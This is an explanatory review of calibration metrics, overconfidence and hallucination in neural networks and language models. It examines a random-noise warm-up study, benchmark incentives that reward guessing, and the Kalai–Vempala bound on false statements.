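# Overconfidence, calibration and hallucination in neural networks: whether dropout, weight decay and adversarial training help

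## Confidence, calibration, hallucination and the three training methods

A neural network learns a task from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. Image classifiers learn to name the object in a photograph, language models to continue a text, and vision-language models to write about a picture. The network gives each answer a probability, which seems to show how far to trust the answer but is often too high. A network is overconfident if, for example, it gives 95% probability to answers of which only 80% are right. Language models also hallucinate, which means they produce fluent, plausible statements that are false or unsupported, such as a date of birth for someone whose birthday appears nowhere in the training text.

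Some researchers think overconfidence causes hallucination. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, attribute the hallucinations of language models to miscalibrated confidence. The argument is that training makes models overconfident, and an overconfident model answers when it should express doubt, so reducing overconfidence should reduce hallucination. Dropout, weight decay and adversarial training are long-established training methods and natural candidates for reducing overconfidence. All three are forms of regularisation, meaning any change to training that aims to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely.

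A training method can improve one of these problems without improving the others. It might bring a model's confidence into line with its accuracy without reducing the number of false statements it makes, or it might help only with noisy inputs. Noise and blur are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Under distribution shift, a model can stay accurate while its confidence becomes badly miscalibrated.

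### From scores to confidence

For every possible answer a network computes a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ possible answers into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The model's answer is the option with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 84%. Doubling all three scores raises it to 98% without changing the answer. So confidence depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, and a network can become more confident without learning anything new.

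Training tends to make a network overconfident. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so a correct answer at 90% has a loss of 0.105, and the same answer at 99% has a loss of 0.010. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which found modern image networks overconfident, pointed out that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by raising its confidence. This is harmless on the training examples, because the answers are right, but the higher confidence carries over to new examples, where some of the answers are wrong.

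A language model uses softmax to assign probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), so a whole sentence has many probabilities and no single obvious measure of confidence. Experimenters either pose multiple-choice questions and read the probability of the chosen option, or ask the model to state its confidence in words, and the two measures can disagree.

A model's answers are calibrated when confidence and accuracy agree: of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% are right. With $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, the condition is

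$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Nobody can check this at every value of $p$ with a finite number of answers. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

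A perfect ECE is 0. ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so it penalises underconfidence as much as overconfidence, and a high ECE alone does not establish that a model is overconfident. ECE also depends on the questions as well as the model, so the same model can have a different ECE on harder questions.

Temperature scaling is the easiest fix for miscalibration. After training, it divides every score by a single number $T$ before applying softmax, using the $T$ that works best on held-out questions. At $T = 2$, the scores 4, 2 and 1 give the top answer a confidence of 63% instead of 84%. Accuracy stays the same because the top answer never changes. The required correction can be large. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) arrived at a temperature of 4.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o on multiple-choice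 factual questions. With two options, dividing the scores by 4.1 turns a confidence of 98% into 72%.

Calibration doesn't measure whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, which a user may care about more. This is called ranking ability and is usually measured by AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Ties count as half a win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

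Both works treat AUROC as unaffected by temperature scaling. This is exactly true with two options but only approximately true with more, because confidence then depends on how the remaining probability is spread. For example, if one question has scores 1, 0 and −20 and another has scores 2, 0 and 0, their confidences are 73% and 79%. At $T = 4$ they become 56% and 45%, which reverses their order. The effect is usually minor, but a small change in AUROC after rescaling is not evidence of a mistake.

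### One hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it is right 90% of the time and reports 95% confidence. On the other 40 it is right 40% of the time and reports 85%. It therefore gives 54 + 16 = 70 right answers and 6 + 24 = 30 wrong ones. The ECE is

$$0.6 \times |0.90 - 0.95| + 0.4 \times |0.40 - 0.85| = 0.03 + 0.18 = 0.21.$$

Histogram binning would correct the confidences to 90% and 40% by replacing each one with the accuracy of answers with similar confidence on held-out questions. ECE would fall to 0, but the model would still give the same 30 wrong answers.

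Calibration starts to matter when the model may abstain, that is, decline to answer. Let it answer only when its confidence is at least 75%. The uncorrected model clears that bar on all 100 questions. The corrected one abstains on the 40 hard questions, and its wrong answers drop from 30 to 6, but 16 right answers disappear with them. Yet the uncorrected model can do equally well if somebody moves the threshold to 90%:

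| Model and threshold | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, 75% | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Corrected, 75% | 54 | 6 | 40 |
| Uncorrected, 90% | 54 | 6 | 40 |

Both versions rank the answers in the same order. Of the 2,100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence in 1,296 and ties in 708, so the AUROC is 0.79 before and after the correction. This ranking determines how many right answers a threshold loses in avoiding a given number of wrong ones. Calibration lets someone who wants answers at least 75% likely to be right set the threshold at 75%, rather than find by trial that it has to be 90%.

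A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model reported 70% on all of the 100 questions, its ECE would be 0 and its AUROC 0.5, and any confidence threshold would accept either every answer or none. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns about this degenerate case. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models and found that the correlation between ECE and AUROC was generally low, and sometimes close to zero. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), a form of histogram binning gave the best calibration but lowered AUROC in most cases, because it reduces finely graded confidences to about ten values.

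Lower confidence reduces false statements only if the model, or the software around it, responds to low confidence by abstaining or hedging. A training method could also reduce false statements by making the model more accurate or better at ranking, but in that case overconfidence would not explain the reduction.

### Do models act on their confidence?

Kumaran and colleagues tested this directly by giving GPT-4o 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, as four-option multiple choice. When it had to choose an answer, it got 63.7% right. They then added an option to abstain and a prompt that urged caution. GPT-4o now answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. Its confidence in the first round predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was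 near 77%.

So GPT-4o applies a rough confidence threshold when deciding whether to answer, but some low-confidence answers still get through. On a separate set of questions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If confidence ranked answers equally well on the test questions, a strict cut-off that let through the same number of answers would have admitted at most about 80 wrong ones in 1,000, whereas GPT-4o gave 134. GPT-4o therefore did not fully use the information in its confidence when deciding whether to abstain.

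To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They recorded its average activity on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted a multiple of the difference while the model answered 500 new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Between these two settings, accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Together, these rates mean that wrong answers rose from about 14 to about 43 per 100 questions, and right answers from about 20 to about 50.

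This is the best evidence for the claim that an overconfident model answers when it should doubt, but it has a weakness. The team sorted questions into "high" and "low" by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The direction they injected therefore reflects willingness to answer as well as belief in the answer, so it is unsurprising that pushing along it changed how often the model answered. The experiment did not test whether a change to training that lowers confidence would have the same effect.

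A rival account explains why models answer when they should doubt without assuming that they are overconfident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam where a wrong answer loses no more marks than a blank. Guessing is then the best policy even for a student who knows exactly how unsure she is. Most benchmarks grade this way, and developers tune models to do well on them. The peer-reviewed follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), makes the same case against using accuracy as the headline score.

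Their remedy is to announce a threshold $t$ with each question, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong one. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$ the deduction is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, apparently a slip.) Applied to the 100 questions above, plain accuracy prefers the model that answers everything, 70 points to 54. With the deduction, that model scores 70 − 90 = −20 and the abstaining one 54 − 18 = 36.

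OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports the same pattern on SimpleQA. The model o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The models were trained differently, so the comparison cannot isolate abstention as the cause of the difference in errors. But an accuracy leaderboard would show them only two percentage points apart, even though o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

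### Two senses of calibration

Theoretical work on hallucination uses "calibration" in a different sense from the one above, and the two are easy to confuse. Calibration of the output distribution compares how often a language model *generates* certain statements with how often those statements occur in the true distribution of text. Kalai and colleagues use a minimal version, in which the statements that the model gives more than some cut-off probability must make up the same share of its output as of real text. They compare this to requiring that a weather forecaster's average forecast match the average amount of rain.

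A model can have a calibrated output distribution but miscalibrated answers, or the reverse. A model that knows the form of the sentence "X was born on such a day" but none of the dates would generate all 365 equally often for each person. Because it favours no statement over any other, it has no group of favoured statements to over-represent, so its output distribution is calibrated even though 364 out of 365 of its statements are false. If it says it is 90% sure when asked about one of its dates, its answers are badly miscalibrated. A second model gives Einstein's birthday with full confidence and answers "I don't know" about everyone else. The answers it gives are calibrated and none is false, but its output distribution is badly miscalibrated because real text contains many other people's birthdays.

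Kalai and colleagues prove that models calibrated in the *distributional* sense must make some false statements. This does not refute the argument that better calibration reduces hallucination, because that argument is about calibration in the everyday sense, which is measured by ECE on answers.

### What counts as a hallucination

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and, following earlier taxonomies, divide them by what they contradict. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt. For example, when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world. When asked to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the same model gave three different wrong dates.

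Other authors define hallucination differently. In summarisation research, a statement is an extrinsic hallucination if it cannot be confirmed from the source document, even when it is true. A related distinction is between factuality errors, which conflict with known facts, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied document or instructions. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) adds a category for ignoring the user's instructions, such as a required format, which stretches the term considerably. For vision-language models, output is judged against the image, and the most studied error is object hallucination, in which the model mentions an object that is not in the image. One suspected cause is that expectations learned from text override what the image shows.

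Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that these definitions differ mainly in what they take as the reference. They imagine giving a model a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and the model replying that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call this reply a hallucination, but a researcher on factual questions would not. A claim that a method "reduces hallucination" therefore means little unless we know which reference it uses.

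Liu and colleagues only partly accept the view that hallucination is mainly a calibration problem. Their example is a software agent whose internal picture of a web page lacks the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it will report uncertainty about how to finish and so avoid a false statement, but the task still fails. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes a different difficulty, which is that models also reproduce common misconceptions, so a wrong answer need not come from guessing. The paper also warns that automatic grading can mark a valid answer wrong merely because the answer key lacks that wording, so a benchmark's error rate is only an approximate measure of hallucination.

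An image classifier that labels a cat as a dog makes an error, but calling the error a hallucination would be confusing because the classifier generates no statement. Experiments on classifiers can show whether a training method improves calibration or resistance to noise, but not whether it reduces hallucination.

### Dropout, weight decay and adversarial training

Ordinary training repeats one step. It computes the loss $L(w)$ for the current weights $w$ on a few examples, then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Dropout, weight decay and adversarial training each change this step.

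Dropout switches off randomly chosen units, the small computing elements that make up the network's layers. For a unit with output $h_i$ and a dropout rate $r$, say 0.1 or 0.5, training uses

$$\tilde{h}_i = \frac{m_i}{1-r}\,h_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } r \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-r. \end{cases}$$

The network draws new values of $m_i$ at every training step. Dividing by $1-r$ keeps the average output unchanged, so all units can stay on at test time. Dropout might lower confidence because the network must work with random units missing, so it cannot rely on just a few units to produce a very high score. A variant called Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropping units at random during testing, runs the same input through the network several times and averages the probabilities. The average is less confident when the passes disagree.

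Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}(w) = L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The gradient of the penalty is $\lambda w$, so the update becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta \nabla L(w).$$

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, so a weight stays large only if fitting the data consistently counteracts the shrinkage. This might lower confidence because smaller weights, especially in the last layer, tend to produce smaller scores, which softmax turns into less extreme probabilities. Scaling down the last layer's weights and offsets by a common factor is identical to raising the softmax temperature. The link between weight size and confidence is weaker in earlier layers because many networks rescale their internal signals, which cancels the effect of smaller weights. Shrinking weights directly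 and adding a penalty on large weights to the loss are no longer equivalent when the optimiser gives each weight its own step size, so programmers have to choose between them.

Adversarial training replaces each training input $x$ with the most damaging version of it that lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$. With $y$ for the correct label and $\delta$ for the alteration, the objective is

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Bigl[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(w;\, x+\delta,\, y) \Bigr].$$

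The inner maximum cannot be computed exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with one or several steps that change the input to raise the loss, then takes an ordinary step on the weights to lower it. Each extra step on the input needs another pass through the network, so the method requires a lot of computation. For images, the alteration is a slight change in pixel values; for text, where no word lies a tiny distance from another, experimenters usually alter the vectors that represent the words. Adversarial training might lower confidence because the loss is very large when the network gives a high probability to the wrong label, and near the border between two classes the worst alteration can often cause this. The alterations are deliberate worst cases, unlike blur or camera noise, so resistance to them does not guarantee resistance to ordinary corruption.

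## An experiment that blames overconfidence: training first on random noise

Guo and colleagues traced overconfidence to a late stage of training, when a network that already classifies its examples correctly keeps raising its confidence. Cheon and Paik, neuroscientists at KAIST in South Korea, argue instead that a network's random starting weights make it overconfident before it has seen any data, and that this makes it hard for confidence and accuracy to align later. They propose briefly training the network on random noise before training it on real data. Their preprint came out in December 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in April 2026 as "Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration", together with a commentary.

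The idea comes from the developing brain, where neurons fire spontaneously before birth, when there is almost nothing to sense. Cheon and Paik think this activity prepares the brain to learn. People can then judge what they know without a separate correction. Artificial networks usually need one, such as rescaling their confidence after training, running them many times per input, or training a second network to spot unfamiliar inputs. Cheon and Paik want calibration to come from learning itself instead. They hope a network that starts out properly uncertain will also hallucinate less.

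### Overconfidence in an untrained network

An untrained network that sorts images into ten equally common categories is right about 10% of the time by chance, so to be calibrated its confidence would have to be about 10%. But its confidence is the largest of ten probabilities that add up to 1, so it can't be below 10%, and it equals 10% only if all ten scores are the same. Random weights produce unequal scores, which push the confidence higher. For example, if the scores are ten draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, they typically run from about −1.5 to 1.5, and softmax turns the largest into a confidence of about 32%.

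So some overconfidence before training is unavoidable with ordinary random weights. Experiments are needed to show how large it is and whether it matters after training. Cheon and Paik first looked at a toy network with two inputs, ten hidden units and two possible answers, which let them map its confidence. The untrained network had arbitrary regions of high confidence. A larger network, built for small colour images, was also overconfident when they fed it noise, and it favoured some categories over others.

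### How the warm-up works

At each step of the warm-up, the training program draws 3,072 new random numbers from a normal distribution, enough to fill a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. It also picks one of the ten labels at random, independently of the numbers, and then performs an ordinary training step on this input and label.

Since the label has nothing to do with the input, the network can do no better than give every label 10%. If it gives label $k$ the probability $p_k$, its average loss under the usual logarithmic measure is

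$$-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\log p_k,$$

which is smallest when every $p_k$ is 0.1. The minimum is $\log 10$, or about 2.30. The ten scores in the example above, with their top probability of 32%, give an average loss of about 2.68. The network can therefore reduce its loss by evening out its probabilities, although its accuracy can't rise above chance. Cheon and Paik saw this pattern: the loss fell during the warm-up and accuracy stayed at chance.

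The random labels need to keep changing during the warm-up, because a network that memorises them gives them high probability, which is the opposite of what the warm-up is for. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* reports that ordinary networks trained on small pictures of clothing with fixed random labels always learned those labels, and began to memorise individual ones after about 40 passes through the data.

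The lower confidence carried over from noise to real pictures. During the warm-up, Cheon and Paik regularly tested the network on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. The network had not trained on either, and its confidence on both fell towards 10%. At this stage it is calibrated only because it cannot yet tell the classes apart and gives them all nearly equal probabilities. The second stage is ordinary training on labelled photographs, and the warm-up would help if confidence then rose no faster than accuracy.

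### Results on familiar images

For the main comparison, Cheon and Paik trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with and without the warm-up, and tested them on new photographs from the same collection. The networks were simple feedforward ones, in which each layer passes its output to the next, and had 256 units per hidden layer. Cheon and Paik repeated the comparison with two to six layers and with training sets of 500 to 32,000 photographs.

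The networks that skipped the warm-up were overconfident, and the warmed-up ones had a significantly lower ECE (P < 0.001, ten networks in each group). With groups of that size, a P-value this small means that the warmed-up network had the lower ECE in at least 90 of the 100 possible pairings between the groups. This shows that the improvement was consistent but doesn't measure its size. The preprint gives the ECE values only in charts, so the exact reduction isn't available.

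Cheon and Paik also subtracted average accuracy from average confidence. For the warmed-up networks, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero (P = 0.131), but ten networks are too few to rule out a small gap. Averaging can also hide errors, since overconfidence on some images cancels underconfidence on others.

Without the warm-up, ECE rose as the training set shrank and as the network got deeper. The warm-up reduced ECE across the combinations of training-set size and depth that Cheon and Paik tried, and helped most when a deep network had little data. They conclude that with the warm-up, calibration no longer depends on the amount of data or the size of the network, but their networks had at most six layers, which is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

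The warmed-up networks were also more accurate, and this alone could have lowered their ECE by bringing accuracy closer to an unchanged level of confidence. To check, Cheon and Paik compared the two kinds of network at points in their training runs where they were equally accurate. The warmed-up networks still had a lower loss and a lower ECE, so higher accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

Networks trained with feedback alignment were also overconfident, and the warm-up again reduced their ECE. Unlike the usual training algorithm, feedback alignment sends the error signal back through fixed random connections instead of the network's own weights. Some neuroscientists find this more plausible as a model of the brain.

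### Results on unfamiliar images

Cheon and Paik next took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and showed them house numbers from SVHN. None of the networks' ten categories, which include "frog" and "truck", fits a house number, so the best they can do is report the minimum confidence, 10%.

Networks without the warm-up were often highly confident about the house numbers, while the warmed-up networks' confidence was closer to 10%. This comparison used 10,000 images, so even a trivial difference would have been statistically significant. Cheon and Paik also ran a better test, which measured how well confidence separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They labelled an image "unfamiliar" if confidence fell below a threshold, tried every threshold from 0 to 1, and calculated the AUROC. The warmed-up networks had a significantly higher AUROC (P < 0.001, again with ten networks), though this AUROC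 also appears only in a chart.

If the warm-up had reduced all confidences by a similar factor, the familiar and unfamiliar images would have stayed in much the same order and the AUROC would have barely changed. The improvement in AUROC suggests that the warm-up lowered confidence more where the network had less basis for a prediction. But the result comes from a single pair of datasets, and photographs of animals and vehicles look very different from house numbers. This comparison also doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones among familiar images, which is what AUROC measured in the earlier examples.

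### Is the starting point really the cause?

In their 2025 conference abstract, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Network Initialization via Pretraining with Random Noise*, Cheon and Paik called random initialisation "a fundamental cause of miscalibration". Their experiments support a weaker claim, that training first on random noise improves calibration in small image classifiers. This warm-up changes the network's initial confidence, but it may change other things too.

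An earlier study from the same laboratory gives a reason to suspect this. In *Pretraining with Random Noise for Fast and Robust Learning without Weight Transport*, Cheon, Lee and Paik (2024) found that noise training helped networks trained by feedback alignment learn faster and generalise better. It also reduced the effective dimensionality of the weights, which led the networks to simpler solutions. If the same happens here, the warm-up may improve calibration partly through regularisation, and initial overconfidence would matter less than Cheon and Paik suppose.

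One test would be to set the last layer's weights and offsets to zero at the start, which makes every score zero and confidence exactly 10% on every input without any noise training. If these networks ended up as well calibrated as the warmed-up ones, that would be good evidence that initial confidence is what matters. The preprint compares only networks with and without the warm-up, so its results can't establish this.

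Some evidence also suggests that overconfidence can develop during training. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* tracked the calibration of four networks and found that all of them went from underconfident to overconfident, so their later overconfidence wasn't simply left over from the start. This fits Guo and colleagues' explanation better than the one based on starting weights, although both could be true. The starting weights might affect how early a network becomes overconfident, or how overconfident it gets.

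The study offers only one small piece of evidence about dropout, weight decay and adversarial training. Cheon and Paik used weight decay, with a constant of 0.001, in both groups. The networks without the warm-up still became overconfident, so weight decay at that strength wasn't enough to prevent it. It may have helped, but there was no group without weight decay to compare against. The preprint has no comparison with dropout or adversarial training.

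The paper also doesn't compare the warm-up with temperature scaling, which is the more serious omission. Cheon and Paik object that corrections after training take extra computation. This is a fair complaint about methods that run a network many times for each input, but temperature scaling takes little computation because it fits a single number. A stronger objection would have been that temperature scaling needs labelled images held out from training, which is a real loss when there are only 1,000, and that a temperature fitted to familiar photographs may be wrong for unfamiliar ones. The warm-up might well do better for these reasons, but without the comparison nobody can tell whether it is worth using where temperature scaling is an option.

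### From classifiers to chatbots

Cheon and Paik did not test whether the warm-up reduces hallucination. All the measurements in their preprint are of the confidence and accuracy of classifiers, and none of the networks generated text. They cite earlier work for the link between miscalibration and hallucination, and in their discussion they say only that they expect the method to help.

The university's publicity went a little further, and some newspapers went further still. KAIST's *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence and Improving Reliability*, a press release from April 2026, says that initial overconfidence "can lead to hallucination in generative AI", but describes no experiment on a language model. El Español's *Así se logra hacer dudar a la IA* (2026) opened with ChatGPT and Gemini and said the study had found the fundamental cause of overconfidence in language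 models. The South Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘난 모르는 상태’ 예열 학습시켰더니…AI, 예측 편향 줄었다* presented the link to hallucination as one of the team's findings. It illustrated the problem with a well-known ChatGPT answer from 2023, in which the fifteenth-century King Sejong throws a MacBook in a rage. Nothing in the experiments resembles that exchange, in which a user asked about an event that never happened and the model invented the details.

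Other reports misdescribed how the networks behaved. Asia Business Daily's *When AI Should Say 'I Don't Know'* said that warmed-up models "respond with 'I do not know.'" The classifiers in the preprint could give only ten answers, and "I do not know" was not one of them. The experimenters, not the networks, applied the threshold that marked an image as unfamiliar. NDTV's *AI Model Finally Learns To Say "I'm Not Sure"* credited the warm-up with "better accuracy and high confidence", though its purpose was to lower confidence. KUST Review, a university magazine, wrote that the method works across different AI systems, but the preprint tested only one simple kind of network, varying its depth, data and training algorithm.

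Going from an unsure classifier to a language model that says "I don't know" is a bigger step than this coverage suggests. A language model that spreads its probability evenly over every possible birthday, like the one described earlier, still gives a date. It produces "I don't know" only if it gives those words a high probability. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o did abstain when its confidence was low, but the researchers had given it that option. A noise warm-up trains a network to spread its probability evenly, which alone doesn't train it to abstain.

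Testing the idea on language models would also be expensive. The warm-up has to happen before a network learns anything, so a developer can't add it to a finished model, whereas noise can be added during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Someone would have to train two language models from scratch on the same text, one with the warm-up and one without, and then count their false statements and abstentions. Even if the warm-up worked, its effect might not last, because language models go through far more training than the networks in the preprint, including later stages that could make them overconfident again.

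Some researchers blame those other parts of training. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, a news article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, reports that MIT researchers traced the overconfidence of reasoning models to a flaw in how developers train them. Their remedy is to reward a model for calibrated confidence as well as for its answers. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Breazeal, 2025) blames the basic training objective of language models, which favours likely text over true text. The study compared 11 already trained models on seven medical tasks, so it can't isolate the cause either.

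Physicians who reviewed the remaining medical hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than gaps in knowledge. A model can make that kind of mistake even on familiar material, which is a reason to doubt that more uncertainty about unfamiliar material would remove most hallucinations. Prompting the models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, without any change to their training.

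## GPT-4's calibration and the proof that calibrated language models make false statements

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The calibration of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was very good after pretraining and clearly worse after post-training, although one aim of post-training was to reduce hallucination.

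*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that, for some kinds of fact, a model that faithfully reproduces the distribution of its training text has to make false statements. This is a reason why reducing overconfidence might not reduce hallucination, as we would expect it to if overconfidence were the main cause.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to A, B, C and D with how often each option was right. The GPT-4 technical report (2023) gives an average gap (ECE) of 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after reinforcement learning, an increase from under one percentage point to about seven.

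This ECE pools all four options instead of using only the one the model chose. The four probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one option is right, so average confidence and average accuracy are both 25% whatever the model does. The figures show that GPT-4's probabilities became less reliable but not, on their own, that it became overconfident.

GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested both models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve as models get larger. But *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that even base models with under a billion weights were remarkably well calibrated,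 and that size had no significant effect. Different post-training might explain the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 just as well.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measured calibration over the meanings of answers, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It compared three versions of a 7-billion-weight model. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were fairly well calibrated, but a third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers), was significantly miscalibrated. The paper attributes the difference to the loss. The loss used to train the first two versions is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, and the loss used in preference training doesn't have this property.

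Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for why pretraining leads to calibration. Take the set $A$ of statements that the model gives more than some cut-off probability. Let $\hat p(A)$ be their share of the model's output and $p(A)$ their share of real text. Now multiply the model's probabilities for these statements by a factor $s$, and rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. The loss changes by

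$$-p(A)\log s + \log\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr),$$

which has slope $\hat p(A) - p(A)$ at $s = 1$. If the two shares differ, then a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, and training has not yet reached its minimum. For example, if the favoured statements make up 70% of the output but only 60% of real text, multiplying their probabilities by about 0.64 corrects the mismatch and lowers the loss by 0.023.

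This seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that the same loss makes image networks overconfident, but the argument concerns the loss on all real text, including text the model hasn't seen. An image network typically trains on the same photographs many times, so it can keep lowering its training loss by becoming overconfident about them. A language model usually trains on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, so it has less opportunity to do this.

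### Why facts that appear once matter

Kalai and Vempala's proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A language model that has learned from many such sentences can easily write another, but if it makes up the details, the sentence will almost certainly be false.

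The proof uses a statistical idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences about people's lunches, and 200 of them state a fact that appears nowhere else. A sentence picked at random from the 1,000 then has a 20% chance of stating a fact that the other 999 don't contain. The next sentence from the same source is compared with 1,000 sentences instead of 999, so its chance of stating a new fact is also about 20%. The share of training facts that appear exactly once, called the monofact rate, is therefore a good estimate of how much of the source the model has not seen.

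A model that matches this source has to produce statements outside its training data about 20% of the time. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of this 20% will be false.

In its simplest form, the theorem holds for at least 99% of training sets:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

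where $n$ is the number of training documents. Suppose the monofact rate is 20%, miscalibration is 5%, there are 100 million documents, and there are a million false lunch statements for every true one. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.0007, so at least 14.9% of the model's lunch statements must be false.

Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term for birthdays is 300/364, or 0.82, which is too large for the bound to be useful. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper fixes this with a new version of the theorem that also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. The new third term is 2 divided by the number of wrong answers per question, or about 0.005 for birthdays. The last term is larger than the original's, but it falls from 12 percentage points with a million training examples to half a point with a billion. With a billion examples, 20% monofacts and 5%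 miscalibration, at least 14% of the answers must be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the monofact rate, so the bound can't be made much stronger.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes the following:

- The source of the text never changes, and each training document is an independent draw from it.
- The training text contains no false statements, and each document states at most one fact.
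- The model writes without a prompt.
- False statements far outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common.

The first three assumptions mostly make the model's task easier, so Kalai and Vempala expect real models to do worse. The last assumption does restrict the result, because some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learns their habits can correctly guess lunches it has never read about. Kalai and Vempala prove a weaker bound that still holds when some lunches are predictable in this way.

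The theorem also covers less than the paper's title suggests. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting court cases that a language model had made up. But they think most references appear several times in the training text, so the theorem gives no reason why models must invent them. A model might invent references because it has too little capacity to store all the real ones. The theorem doesn't apply to arithmetic either, because a model can learn the rules.

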